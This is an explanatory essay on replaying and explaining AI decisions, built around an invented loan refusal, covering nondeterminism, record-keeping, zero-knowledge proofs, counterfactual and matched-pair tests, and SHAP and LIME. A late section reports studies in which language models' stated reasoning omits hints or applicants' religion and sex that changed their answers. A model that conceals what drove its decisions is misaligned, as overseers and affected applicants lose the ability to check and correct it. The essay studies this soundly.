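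None of the 14 combinations always returned the same output, and in 12 of them at least one label changed. One requirement called for at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level for each meter. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The quoted evidence changed more often than the labels. Through Anthropic's own service, the same model changed its label on 11 of the 70 prompts and cited different passages on 23. This matters for anyone who has to sign the assessment, because an expert would check those passages.

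These figures mix rounding errors with deliberate randomness, since eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature of 0. Suzuki also states, correctly, that the four combinations involving Google's Gemini models accept the setting but ignore it. Google's developer guide says that temperature and two related settings have no effect from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and that future generations will reject requests that include them. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives the same rule for business customers. Google advises anyone who wants more determinism to write explicit rules into the model's instructions. This may narrow the range of answers, but it doesn't switch off the random choice of tokens or fix the order of the additions.

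The Gemini models had some of the steadiest labels in the study. For every prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but a few labels changed from one day to the next. A customer who tested it for only one day would have thought it stable. Five identical runs are weak evidence of stability, because by Suzuki's calculation they rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

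Suzuki then built a system that did repeat. It ran Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on a single type of GPU with batch-invariant operations. Across 700 runs of 70 prompts, each prompt always produced the same output. To isolate the cause, Suzuki also sent the prompts from eight senders at once, with and without batch invariance. Without it, the output varied on 58 prompts and the label on five. Turning it on eliminated this variation but made the job take 18% longer.

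Before the model runs, other software extracts text from the documents, using optical character recognition for scanned pages. It then splits the text into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the six passages most relevant to the requirement. Several of these steps also use neural networks, and their results vary for the same reason. When Suzuki turned off batch invariance only for reading scanned pages, the extracted text changed in 13 of 42 scanned documents.

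With every step fixed, the system produced 776 assessments of 83 devices from 337 documents. Every stage produced exactly the same bytes when Suzuki repeated the process on another day, interrupted it, reversed the order of the documents or moved it to another machine with the same model of GPU. Suzuki's employer sells the system, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the result when the study appeared. The study didn't measure how often the assessments were right, and repeating them can't show this.

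### What to store

Moving the system to a different model of GPU, Nvidia's H100, changed 34 of the 776 labels. Some of these changes happened because earlier steps had picked out different passages. But 30 labels changed even among the 650 assessments where the prompt was identical. A second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly, so these changes came from the two GPU models doing the arithmetic differently, not from either chip being unreliable.

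Anyone who wants to replay a decision therefore has to store a good deal more than the question and the answer.

| What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters, or at least its exact version | The name of a model can stay the same while its behaviour changes |
| The full prompt, including standing instructions, temperature and any seed for random choices | Any change to the input can change the output |
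| The retrieved data, such as a credit report or document passages | One common search tool changed its results for 3 of 33 queries when Suzuki rebuilt its index from the same data |
| The result of every tool the system used | A database or web page may give a different answer later |
| The software versions and settings | Lowering one limit on how much text the software handled at once changed six labels in one of Suzuki's runs and eight in another |
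| The hardware, including the model of GPU and its driver | The H100 changed 34 labels |
| The original output | Without it there is nothing to compare the replay with |

Anyone replaying a refusal can start from the network's finished parameters, so the lender does not have to be able to rebuild the network from scratch, which is far harder. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what rebuilding would take, including the training data, the random numbers drawn during training and the layout of the machines.

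Pryce's form should therefore identify the file of parameters, the software and its settings, and the type of machine. If it records only that she approved "the credit network", nobody can tell later whether the system that refused the applicant is the one she signed for. Suzuki found that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its label on four prompts through one service and on none through another, and concluded that a validation record naming only the model "does not identify what was validated".

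Keeping all this for long enough is another problem. European rules require manufacturers to keep the technical documents for a medical device for at least 10 years, or 15 for an implant, but a GPU model may disappear from the market sooner. Once it does, the stored output is the only evidence of what the system produced.

### Hosted models and agents

A customer of a hosted model can't store the model's parameters, so it has to rely on the provider to keep the old version running. Providers often don't keep it for long. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and on 8 October began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A lender that replayed an August decision in November, using the model name in its records, would get an answer from a different model. If the answer differed, the lender couldn't tell whether the original decision was due to chance.

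The provider's logs may not help either. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a log, generally available since 30 October 2026, that records each request's model, region, number of tokens and any error, but never the prompt or the response. A customer can use it to check a bill, but has to keep the text somewhere else to replay decisions. New paid projects on the Gemini API have stored their requests by default since 26 October, while older projects keep their existing setting.

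Agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as search engines and databases, are even harder to replay. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so one different word in a search query can change the rest of the task. The data an agent looks up can also change. If it checks an applicant's bank balance in March, it may find a different balance in June. A replay therefore has to give the agent the stored results instead of letting it look again. It must also prevent the agent from repeating actions such as sending a letter or moving money.

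Stored results aren't enough to repeat a decision if the agent has gone. On 17 September 2026 Google replaced the May version of its hosted Antigravity agent and scheduled the old one to shut down by 5 October. The new version has different tools. For example, it edits a file by replacing particular lines, while the old one rewrote the whole file. After the shutdown, a customer's records would still show what the old agent did, but they wouldn't match any agent the customer could run.

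### Proving that the rule was followed

Even a perfect replay convinces only the person who runs it. The refused applicant can't run the network, and the lender won't share it, because competitors could copy it and applicants could learn to trick it. They have to take the lender's word that the network produced the 0.47, and that nobody lowered the score by hand or swapped in another network after the complaint arrived.

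In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, proposed a way for organisations to demonstrate what they call procedural regularity. This means that the organisation settled its rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, that it applied the same rule to everyone, and that each decision follows from the rule and the recorded inputs. Random choices are allowed if no interested party can control them. The organisation can demonstrate this without publishing the rule, using two tools from cryptography.

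The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender takes the file containing its network and cut-off, *f*, adds a long random number, *r*, and puts both through a mathematical function that turns them into a short string, *c*, which it publishes. Nobody can work out the network from the string. The lender also can't feasibly find a different network that gives the same string, so it can't replace the network later and claim it is the original.

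The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the applicant's case, *x* is the application and *y* is the score of 0.47. The lender proves this statement:

*There is a network f and a number r that together produce the published string c, and f gives the score y for the application x.*

Roughly speaking, the lender's software turns the calculation into a long list of equations and disguises the numbers in them. The applicant's software then checks random combinations of the equations. If the score did not come from the committed network, some of the equations would be false, and the check would almost certainly fail. The applicant already knows *x*, *y* and *c*, and learns nothing new about *f* except that it produced the score.

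Suzuki's system uses a simpler, related method. It stores a short digital fingerprint of every result, and each entry in its records depends on the one before, so anybody who altered an old entry would have to alter all the later ones too. This takes much less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, which needs far more than the decision itself. But an auditor can confirm that the system produces those results only by seeing the documents and running the model, which an applicant usually can't do.

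A proof of procedural regularity would not have helped the victims of Robodebt. The government could have committed to its averaging formula in advance and proved that it used the formula to calculate every debt, and the debts would still have been unlawful. Kroll and colleagues recognise this, and note that an organisation can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that its secret rule has a particular property. Somebody first has to decide which properties a fair rule should have.

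The method also has to be in place from the start. Pryce's lender could have published the string on the day she signed the form. If it publishes one now, after the applicant's letter, it can prove that this network gives 0.47, but not that the lender was using this network when it refused the loan.

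## What can repeated testing show when no explanation exists?

Joan Pryce can learn a good deal about how the network behaves, even though she can't find out why it gave the applicant 0.47. Her staff can run the application again, change one entry at a time, compare applicants who differ in a single respect, and count the network's past mistakes, all without understanding its parameters. The lender and the figures below are invented.

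The thousand replays that the staff have already run are the least informative test, because they show only that the score wasn't a random glitch. If somebody had typed the applicant's debts as £9,000 instead of £900, the network would have returned the same wrong score all thousand times, so the replays can't show whether the score is correct.

### What would have changed the refusal?

Suppose the application lists an income of £28,000, debts of £9,000, one missed payment and six years in the same job. In a counterfactual test, the staff change one entry, keep the rest the same and run the network again.

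| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | Refuse |
| Income of £30,000 | 0.49 | Refuse |
| Income of £31,000 | 0.50 | Approve |
| Debts of £6,000 | 0.49 | Refuse |
| Debts of £5,000 | 0.50 | Approve |
| No missed payment | 0.53 | Approve |

The decision changes somewhere between £30,000 and £31,000 of income. To find the exact point, the staff try £30,500, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten runs narrow the range to less than a pound and put the change at £30,640. This method assumes that the score crosses 0.50 only once in that range. If the score rises, falls and rises again, halving the range finds one crossing and may miss a lower one. The staff can check for this by trying every whole-pound income from £28,000 to £31,000, about 3,000 runs that a small network can do in seconds.

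The lender can now write to the applicant: "We refused your application, which gave an income of £28,000. If it had given £30,640, with nothing else different, we would have approved it." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed statements of this kind in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They look for the changed application, *x′*, that is closest to the real one, *x*, and gets the result the person wanted. For this lender, the problem is to

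*make d(x, x′) as small as possible, provided that f(x′) ≥ 0.50,*

where *f* is the network and *d* is the total size of the changes. A pound of income and a pound of debt aren't equally large changes, so the method divides each change by how much that entry typically varies between people. If incomes typically lie £8,000 from the middle income, and debts £4,000 from the middle debt, then earning £2,640 more counts as 0.33 and owing £4,000 less counts as 1. The income change is therefore the closest. But the applicant may find it easier to pay off a debt than to get a raise, so the lender should mention both. Part of the purpose, as the philosopher Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, notes, was to show people how they could change their situation to get a different result.

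A lender can find such statements for an inscrutable network just by running it. They are definite because the network's results are repeatable. If the score varied from run to run, the lender could give the applicant only a probability.

Popular explanation tools such as LIME instead build a second, simpler model that imitates the network around one case, and then describe the simpler model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, show how this can mislead. They imagine a law school that uses a neural network to admit students on two numbers, an entrance-test score and a college grade average. A straight-line imitation of the network suggests that someone with a test score of 175 needs a grade average of only about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4. Running the network itself would have given the right figure. Babic and Cohen accept that letting applicants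 try out a model has limited benefits, but point out that the boundary between acceptance and rejection moves whenever the school updates the model. The lender's £30,640 is likewise correct only for the version that refused the applicant.

A test can also change one entry on a form and keep the rest fixed, but an applicant who changes one thing in real life may change others too. Suppose the applicant takes the advice and finds a new job that pays £31,000. Their time with their employer drops from six years to zero, and the new application scores 0.45. The lender's statement was still true, because it applied only "with nothing else different".

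A counterfactual also doesn't reveal the mechanism. The network may respond to income regardless of postcode, or only among people who live in the applicant's postcode, and the staff would get £30,640 either way. But they do know that income made a difference, which observers of human decisions usually can't establish. In another of Babic and Cohen's examples, a prisoner asks a court clerk why the judge refused parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of one as the reason. That explanation fits the facts, but one based on the colour of the prisoners' T-shirts might fit them too. The lender can change the income and rerun its network, but nobody can rerun the judge's decision with the diploma added.

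### Pairs that differ in one trait

Pryce may also want to know whether the network treats men and women alike. In a matched-pair test, her staff copy an application, change only a protected trait such as sex, and compare the two decisions. Suppose they do this with 2,000 past applications, and 12 decisions change. If human underwriters had made the decisions, those 12 differences might just be ordinary inconsistency. Because the network is repeatable, each one shows that the applicant would have received a different decision if the form had given the other sex.

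If a lender leaves sex out of the inputs, all 2,000 pairs will match, but only because the network never receives the entry that the staff changed. The network can still pick up sex or race indirectly. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, warns that an algorithm may learn stand-ins for race, such as an address, a name or a combination of features that nobody would recognise.

The staff can test the stand-ins they suspect. Suppose they take the same 2,000 applications and change each applicant's postcode from a mostly white one to a mostly Black one with similar incomes and house prices. This turns 66 approvals into refusals and 14 refusals into approvals. If the change were equally likely to help or hurt an applicant, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times. The result is strong evidence that the network penalises the second postcode, but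 it provides no evidence about stand-ins that nobody thought of.

It can also be unclear what the staff should hold fixed. A woman who spent three years at home with her children has a gap in her employment record. If the staff change only her sex, they compare her with a man who has the same gap, although men are less likely than women to have one. More runs of the network won't settle whether that comparison is fair.

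Looking at results for whole groups avoids having to guess the stand-ins. Buijsman reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, without any explanation of the model. The lender could compare refusal rates for men and women, but these may differ because their finances do. A better comparison is between men and women who would have repaid, but the lender has to know which applicants those are.

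### Counting wrongful refusals

For the validation tests, the lender ran the network on old loans whose outcome it already knew. Suppose these included 2,000 borrowers who had repaid, and the network would have refused 100 of them. The estimated rate of wrongful refusal is 5%, or one good applicant in 20. The usual formula for the margin of error gives

*0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.01,*

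so the true rate for borrowers like these is probably between 4% and 6%.

However, the lender had approved loans for all 2,000 people. The records leave out anyone it refused under its old rules, and the network may do much worse with them. The only direct way to find out is to lend to some people the network would refuse. Suppose the lender gives loans to 400 applicants picked at random from those with scores between 0.45 and 0.49. If 188 repay, the repayment rate is 47%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

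The network's scores for this group matched the outcomes, which counts in its favor. But if the lender had followed the network, it would have wrongly refused 188 people who were going to repay. The experiment can't show whether the applicant who scored 0.47 would have been among those 188 or among the 212 who didn't repay. An explanation of the score might not show this either, since there can be sensible grounds for uncertainty about an applicant. The experiment also leaves the lender with 212 bad loans.

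### When every test passes

The lender can run some tests without waiting to see who repays. For instance, a higher income shouldn't lower an applicant's score if nothing else changes. Suppose the staff pick 3,000 applications at random, add £1,000 to each income, and find that no score falls. They can then estimate an upper limit on how common this fault is among applications they haven't tested.

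If a fraction *p* of all applications have the fault, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 3,000 tests, the limit is one in 1,000. If the fault were more common than that, the staff would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But a lender with 100,000 applicants a year could still have 100 whose score falls when their income rises. To lower the limit to one in a million, the staff would need three million tests without a failure. The shortcut overestimates the limit when there are few tests. For five tests, it gives 60%, while the exact equation gives 45%, the figure Suzuki calculated for five identical runs of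 a language model.

The formula assumes that the staff draw the tests at random from the population the lender will serve, that the network stays the same, and that the staff notice and count every failure. It also assumes that the tests are independent, which is easy to get wrong with a repeatable system. A thousand replays of one application are only one test of whether the network judges applicants well. Putting *n* = 1,000 into the formula gives 0.3%, but this is an upper limit only on the chance that the next replay will produce a different score.

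The limit also doesn't hold for people who look for a weak spot. If a broker submits 50 versions of a client's form until one passes, those forms are not a random sample from the population.

### Cases nobody tried

Random tests are good at measuring common faults but poor at finding rare ones. An application with only ten entries, each with 100 possible values, could be filled in 10²⁰ ways, and a computer testing a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. At a 2022 panel, the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez compared partial views of a large model to snapshots of the ground. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, each small patch may look flat even though the patches together make up a mountain.

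Some failures are too strange for anyone to anticipate. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Similarly, an approved applicant's score at the lender might drop from 0.52 to 0.46 just because their salary arrived on the 27th of the month instead of the 28th. Once staff know about this fault, they can test thousands of other applications for it. But because they don't know what causes it, they can't tell which other trivial details might also flip a decision. An explanation would be especially useful here because staff would then know where to look next.

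Good results can also stop being a guide to the future even if the network stays exactly the same. Suppose it wrongly refuses 4% of good applicants with salaried jobs and 14% of those who are self-employed. If nine in ten good applicants are salaried, the overall rate is

*0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%.*

If a recession pushes many people into self-employment and only six in ten are salaried, the rate rises to 8%, even though the network is no worse for either group than before. In practice the rates within each group could change too, since a recession also affects who can repay. A frozen model doesn't adjust to these changes, so Pryce would have to keep repeating the tests on recent applicants.

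### The case for reliability

Even after all these tests, Pryce has no explanation for the score. Several authors think she may not need one, and they argue largely from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors shouldn't give up accuracy to get an explanation in areas where nobody understands the underlying causes. A less accurate tool would leave some diseases undiagnosed and send other patients for unnecessary tests. Buijsman reports that London also pointed out that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of paracetamol. Researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain, but people have trusted it for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

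The comparison with paracetamol is fair for a diagnostic tool that has gone through similar trials, but weaker for the lender. Researchers in a drug trial record what happens to people with and without the drug, whereas a lender normally learns nothing about the people it refuses. A patient can also stop taking a drug that doesn't help, but an applicant can't decline to be scored and still get the loan.

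Two other defenders of opaque medical systems, Durán and Jongsma, require more than good test results before they call a system reliable. Buijsman explains that a system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail their standard even if it did well in technical tests, because experts have no reason to think that face shape indicates criminality. The condition is sensible, and Pryce's network appears to meet it, since income, debts and missed payments are plainly relevant to repayment. But she doesn't know whether the network uses them in a relevant way.

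In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) defend opaque systems by comparing them with human decision-makers. People often don't know why they decided as they did, and they make up reasons afterwards without realising it. The paper quotes a researcher who says that human credit checkers are more likely to lend to a well-groomed young person than to someone dishevelled. A House of Lords committee nevertheless wanted to keep AI out of decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a full explanation. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard because no human decision-maker can meet that requirement.

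They still want a machine's decisions, even when it is accurate, to come with the sort of reasons people give each other, such as which factors counted most or what would have to change. In one of their examples, a car insurer tells a customer that they would have got its lowest price if they had done no more than a tenth of their driving after dark. This is a counterfactual, so Pryce could give the applicant a good part of what they ask for. They also want regular performance checks for high-stakes decisions, whether a person or a machine is deciding.

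Babic and Cohen have argued on both sides. In 2023 they rejected the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's suggestion that a bank could justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fitted the facts, such as a low credit score, even if it wasn't the actual reason. They imagined a judge who mentions a lack of remorse only when giving Black defendants longer sentences. Each stated reason would be acceptable, but the pattern would be racist. They wanted simple models that people can follow to be the default, and thought them worth some loss of accuracy in criminal justice and perhaps in allocating organs for transplant. The loss was small in their law-school example, where a simple formula misclassified nine of 150 students and the neural network misclassified six.

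Three years later, writing with the ethicist Julian Savulescu, they argued that people can trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and justifiable. An explanation has to give the reasons that actually produced a decision, which they think current explanation tools can't do, but a justification needs only reasons that make the decision acceptable. Their example is Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. The hospital should be able to defend his place by citing how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely the operation is to succeed and whether race affected the order. If the algorithm placed 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of 50 healthier Black patients in their twenties, it is hard to see how the hospital could defend that order.

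Repeated testing works well for a queue, because an auditor can judge whether the whole order is acceptable. It is less satisfactory for one refused applicant. If the lender says the applicant's debts were too high, that reason would justify the refusal even if the network had ignored the debts. Babic and Cohen objected to this kind of explanation in 2023. Counterfactual tests provide a partial check. If staff change the debts to zero and the score stays at 0.47, the lender should not give the debts as its reason.

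Two legal scholars, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), make a more general proposal in *Beyond Explainability*. They sort systems by whether tests have shown them to be reliable and whether anyone can explain them. They would call Pryce's network "valid-opaque" if it passed its tests. They think validation is the more practical safeguard where an explanation would be too expensive or would make the system less accurate, and they want independent bodies to test high-risk systems both before and after launch. But they say validation mustn't become an excuse for keeping systems opaque, and they leave open how far anyone can validate a system when conditions keep changing. Their policy proposal includes no experiment to show that validation catches the errors an explanation would have caught.

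### What accuracy leaves out

Buijsman makes the strongest case against relying on accuracy alone, because he grants his opponents' premise that only results matter. In high-stakes work, an AI system usually advises a person, so its accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decisions. People may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and in some experiments they did no better with an accurate system than without one. Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people tell when the system is right, although he admits that current explanation tools mostly haven't helped.

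His other argument is that mistakes are harder to correct without an explanation. An applicant who can see the data can point out a wrong figure, but can't challenge the reasoning without knowing what it was. The engineers face a similar problem, because most errors are subtler than mistaking the moon for an orange light, and retraining the system without knowing the cause may not fix them.

The argument about advice hardly applies to Pryce's lender, because the network's score decides the outcome. The argument about correction does apply, though repeatability makes the problem smaller than Buijsman suggests. The engineers can reproduce an error and change the inputs until it disappears. After retraining, they can check that the error has gone and that thousands of other decisions haven't got worse. Programmers deal with many ordinary bugs in much the same way. But this helps only with errors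 that somebody has noticed, and a lender rarely notices a wrongful refusal.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, people who care only about results have no grounds to object to it. The dispute is therefore partly factual, and the answer will vary from one use to another.

### Which cases need reasons?

Robbins sorts AI outputs by whether somebody can check them independently. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will take a biopsy, and after that it makes no moral difference which pattern in the photograph led to the classification. Nobody can check in this way whether a job candidate was the best one, because even a successful employee may have been a worse choice than somebody the firm rejected. Robbins puts loan refusals in the same category as hiring.

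In the mole example, however, doctors have less reason to biopsy a mole that the system has classified as harmless, so missed cancers, like wrongful refusals, can stay hidden for a long time. Tests have to include some of these moles, just as the lender had to make some loans against the network's recommendation.

With that condition, London's side is right when the correct answer is a fact, mistakes of both kinds are discovered, and new cases resemble the tested ones. Reading number plates and many kinds of medical scan can meet these requirements. It would be wrong to choose a less accurate cancer test because its errors were easier to explain.

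Critics of relying on accuracy are right about cases in which people disagree over the correct answer, such as who the best candidate is or which queue for kidneys is fairest. Testing can't measure accuracy without an agreed answer to compare against. The institution has to defend its criteria, and it can't do that properly without knowing which criteria the system applies. Robbins doesn't think explanation tools can solve this problem, because they put one opaque process on top of another. He advises against using black-box models wherever people need to be able to follow the decision.

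A loan falls between these cases. Whether someone repays is a matter of fact, but the lender observes it only for the people it accepts. Good test results can justify Pryce's decision to approve the network, and the counterfactuals give the applicant something to act on, but neither shows that this refusal had acceptable grounds.

The lender could avoid much of the problem by using the network only to approve applications. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. An employee assesses every other claim without AI, so a person makes every rejection and can give reasons for it. Pryce's lender could likewise approve everyone at 0.50 or above and send the rest to an underwriter who doesn't see the score. The network would then decide only the cases whose outcomes the lender can observe. The underwriter would give the applicant with 0.47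 reasons for the decision, although Zerilli and colleagues would warn that the underwriter might be wrong about their own reasons.

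## Do explanations and human review help people catch a system's errors?

Joan Pryce could also install software meant to explain the network's scores, such as SHAP or LIME, the two best-known programs. Either would run the network on altered copies of the refused application and return a list of factors with a number for each. Pryce could then write the applicant a fuller letter, and a reviewer would have something to check. But the list is useful only if it is accurate and helps its readers notice mistakes.

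### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP relies on the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, describe how it carries over to a decision. The "members" are the entries on the form, and what they divide is the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. SHAP starts with every entry hidden, reveals them one at a time, and notes how far the score moves at each step. While an entry is hidden, SHAP fills it in with values from other people's forms. The size of a step can depend on what SHAP has already revealed, so it takes an average:

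*contribution of an entry = average, over all possible orders, of (score just after revealing it − score just before).*

Suppose the lender's average score is 0.60. To keep the sums short, we can treat everything on the form except income as a single entry, the "record".

| Order | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then record | 0.60 to 0.57 (income: −0.03) | 0.57 to 0.47 (record: −0.10) |
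| Record, then income | 0.60 to 0.52 (record: −0.08) | 0.52 to 0.47 (income: −0.05) |

Income's average contribution is −0.04 and the record's is −0.09. Together they make −0.13, which is exactly the gap between 0.60 and 0.47.

The contributions always add up in this way, but they are averages over mixtures, such as this applicant's income with a stranger's debts, and some of the mixtures may describe nobody who exists. Because the contributions add up, they can be mistaken for a record of what happened inside the network. A form with 12 entries also has 4,096 possible sets of revealed entries, so a common version of SHAP tries only a random sample of them.

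LIME makes thousands of small random changes to the application and runs the network on each version. It then fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original, and uses the formula's slopes as the explanation.

### One score, several explanations

The network gives 0.47 every time, but its explanation can change from run to run because both tools, LIME and SHAP, draw random samples. Patel (2026) measured this in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, using a frozen model that predicts from 1994 US census records whether somebody earns more than $50,000. Patel explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people several times. The figures in the explanations changed even when everything else stayed the same, and LIME's were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's. Fixing the random numbers would make an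 explanation repeatable, but a different set would have produced a different explanation.

Patel then rounded each person's age to the middle of a band before the model received it. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. For between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same but SHAP's figure for age changed by more than reruns could normally account for. The ranking of the factors hardly changed, and the top three were usually identical. So a letter that names the three main factors would probably stay the same after this kind of change, but one that says how much each factor counted would not.

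A dishonest lender could hide how much its model relies on age by regrouping the data before running SHAP. Hwang and colleagues imagine a lender that has wrongly refused Ann, aged 30. SHAP shows that her age mattered a great deal, which worries the lender's lawyers. The lender keeps the same model but regroups ages into "below 50" and "50 and above" before running SHAP again, and age then ranks lower. In their tests on US census data, a similar regrouping moved age from first place to fifth for one person without changing the prediction. Merging white and Black people into one category could reduce the apparent importance of race to almost nothing. Analysts routinely regroup data like this for innocent reasons, so an outsider would find it hard to tell that anyone had hidden anything.

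Explanation tools can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 had seen this happen. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the answers showed that people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite tool, or did not know how to settle them.

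Some of this disagreement is harmless. SHAP compares the applicant with other people, while LIME measures how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's own figures. Both can be right, but an applicant who wants a single answer still doesn't have one.

Even a stable figure may not identify a reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes an applicant who loses points for revolving credit, such as credit cards. The figure for that group of entries doesn't show whether the applicant owed too much, had used too much of their limit, or had too low a limit. Secondary reasons are even less reliable. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used credit-card data from Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest factors kept their ranks from one model to another, while those in the middle often changed places.

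Pryce would do better to rely on the counterfactual tests for the letter to the applicant, because anyone with access to the network can check a claim like "At £30,640 the network would have approved you."

### The reasons a language model writes down

A language model can write an explanation of its decision in ordinary English. Many recent models also produce a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. If this working were a full record of what produced the decision, a reviewer could find the explanation by reading it.

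Researchers usually plant a hint to check whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

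Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model acknowledged the hint in its working in 69.7% of them. That rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate was 79.4% when the hint came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% when it was a reminder of the model's own supposed earlier answer.

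These percentages are uncertain because they vary between studies and scoring methods. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. When Young judged the same outputs by a second method, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. Still, the studies all found that omissions are common and that a reader can't tell from the text when one has occurred.

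A model's final answer is much less likely than its working to mention a hint that influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classified 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the working mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. Someone who reads only the reasons in the final answer therefore misses most of the evidence of the hint's influence.

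Much of what agents act on comes from emails, files and web pages that they fetch with tools, and their written reasoning may be less likely to disclose the influence of this material. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models evidence of a person's preferences, for example on politics. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When the answers followed the preference, every model's written reasoning was less likely to record the decision to follow it if the evidence had come through a tool. The difference was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another.

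The most relevant experiment for a lender is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had seven language models, most of them released in 2025, approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications, then changed one trait at a time and checked whether the decision changed. Adding a sentence about the applicant's religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications with the same finances, the model's reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as decisive against one applicant but as outweighed by good credit for the other. Where religion had changed the decision, the reasoning cited it only 12.4% of the time. Five of the models also favoured women, by around two percentage points, but rarely gave sex as a reason.

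A reviewer who read either of those decisions alone would have seen a sensible argument about debt. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect by running matched pairs, and Pryce's staff can run the same test on a network that gives no reasons.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Any short account of a computation with billions of steps has to leave things out. In cases where the working never mentioned the hint, they replaced the working with three dots. The answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model, so the working had contributed to it. When they gave the models 16 attempts, one small model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases, although other models stayed below 50% and extra attempts hardly helped with other kinds of hint.

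They are right that silence about a hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false. But a refused applicant wants to know which factor made the difference, and an account that omits it is inadequate even if everything else in it is true. A reviewer also won't normally read 16 versions.

The law firm Debevoise takes a more relaxed view in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025). It accepts that a language model's account of its own decision almost certainly won't be accurate, but asks whether a loan officer really knows how much her view of the economy influenced her decision to refuse a loan. The comparison is fair, and Zerilli and colleagues made a similar one. But it lowers the standard for machines to the human one, and gives no reason to treat a model's stated reasons as evidence of how it reached its decision.

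### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that all this effort is misplaced. She argues that a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model in every case, people could use it instead. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data, so a program that imitates a crime-prediction model might attribute somebody's bad score to their being Black, when the model never used race.

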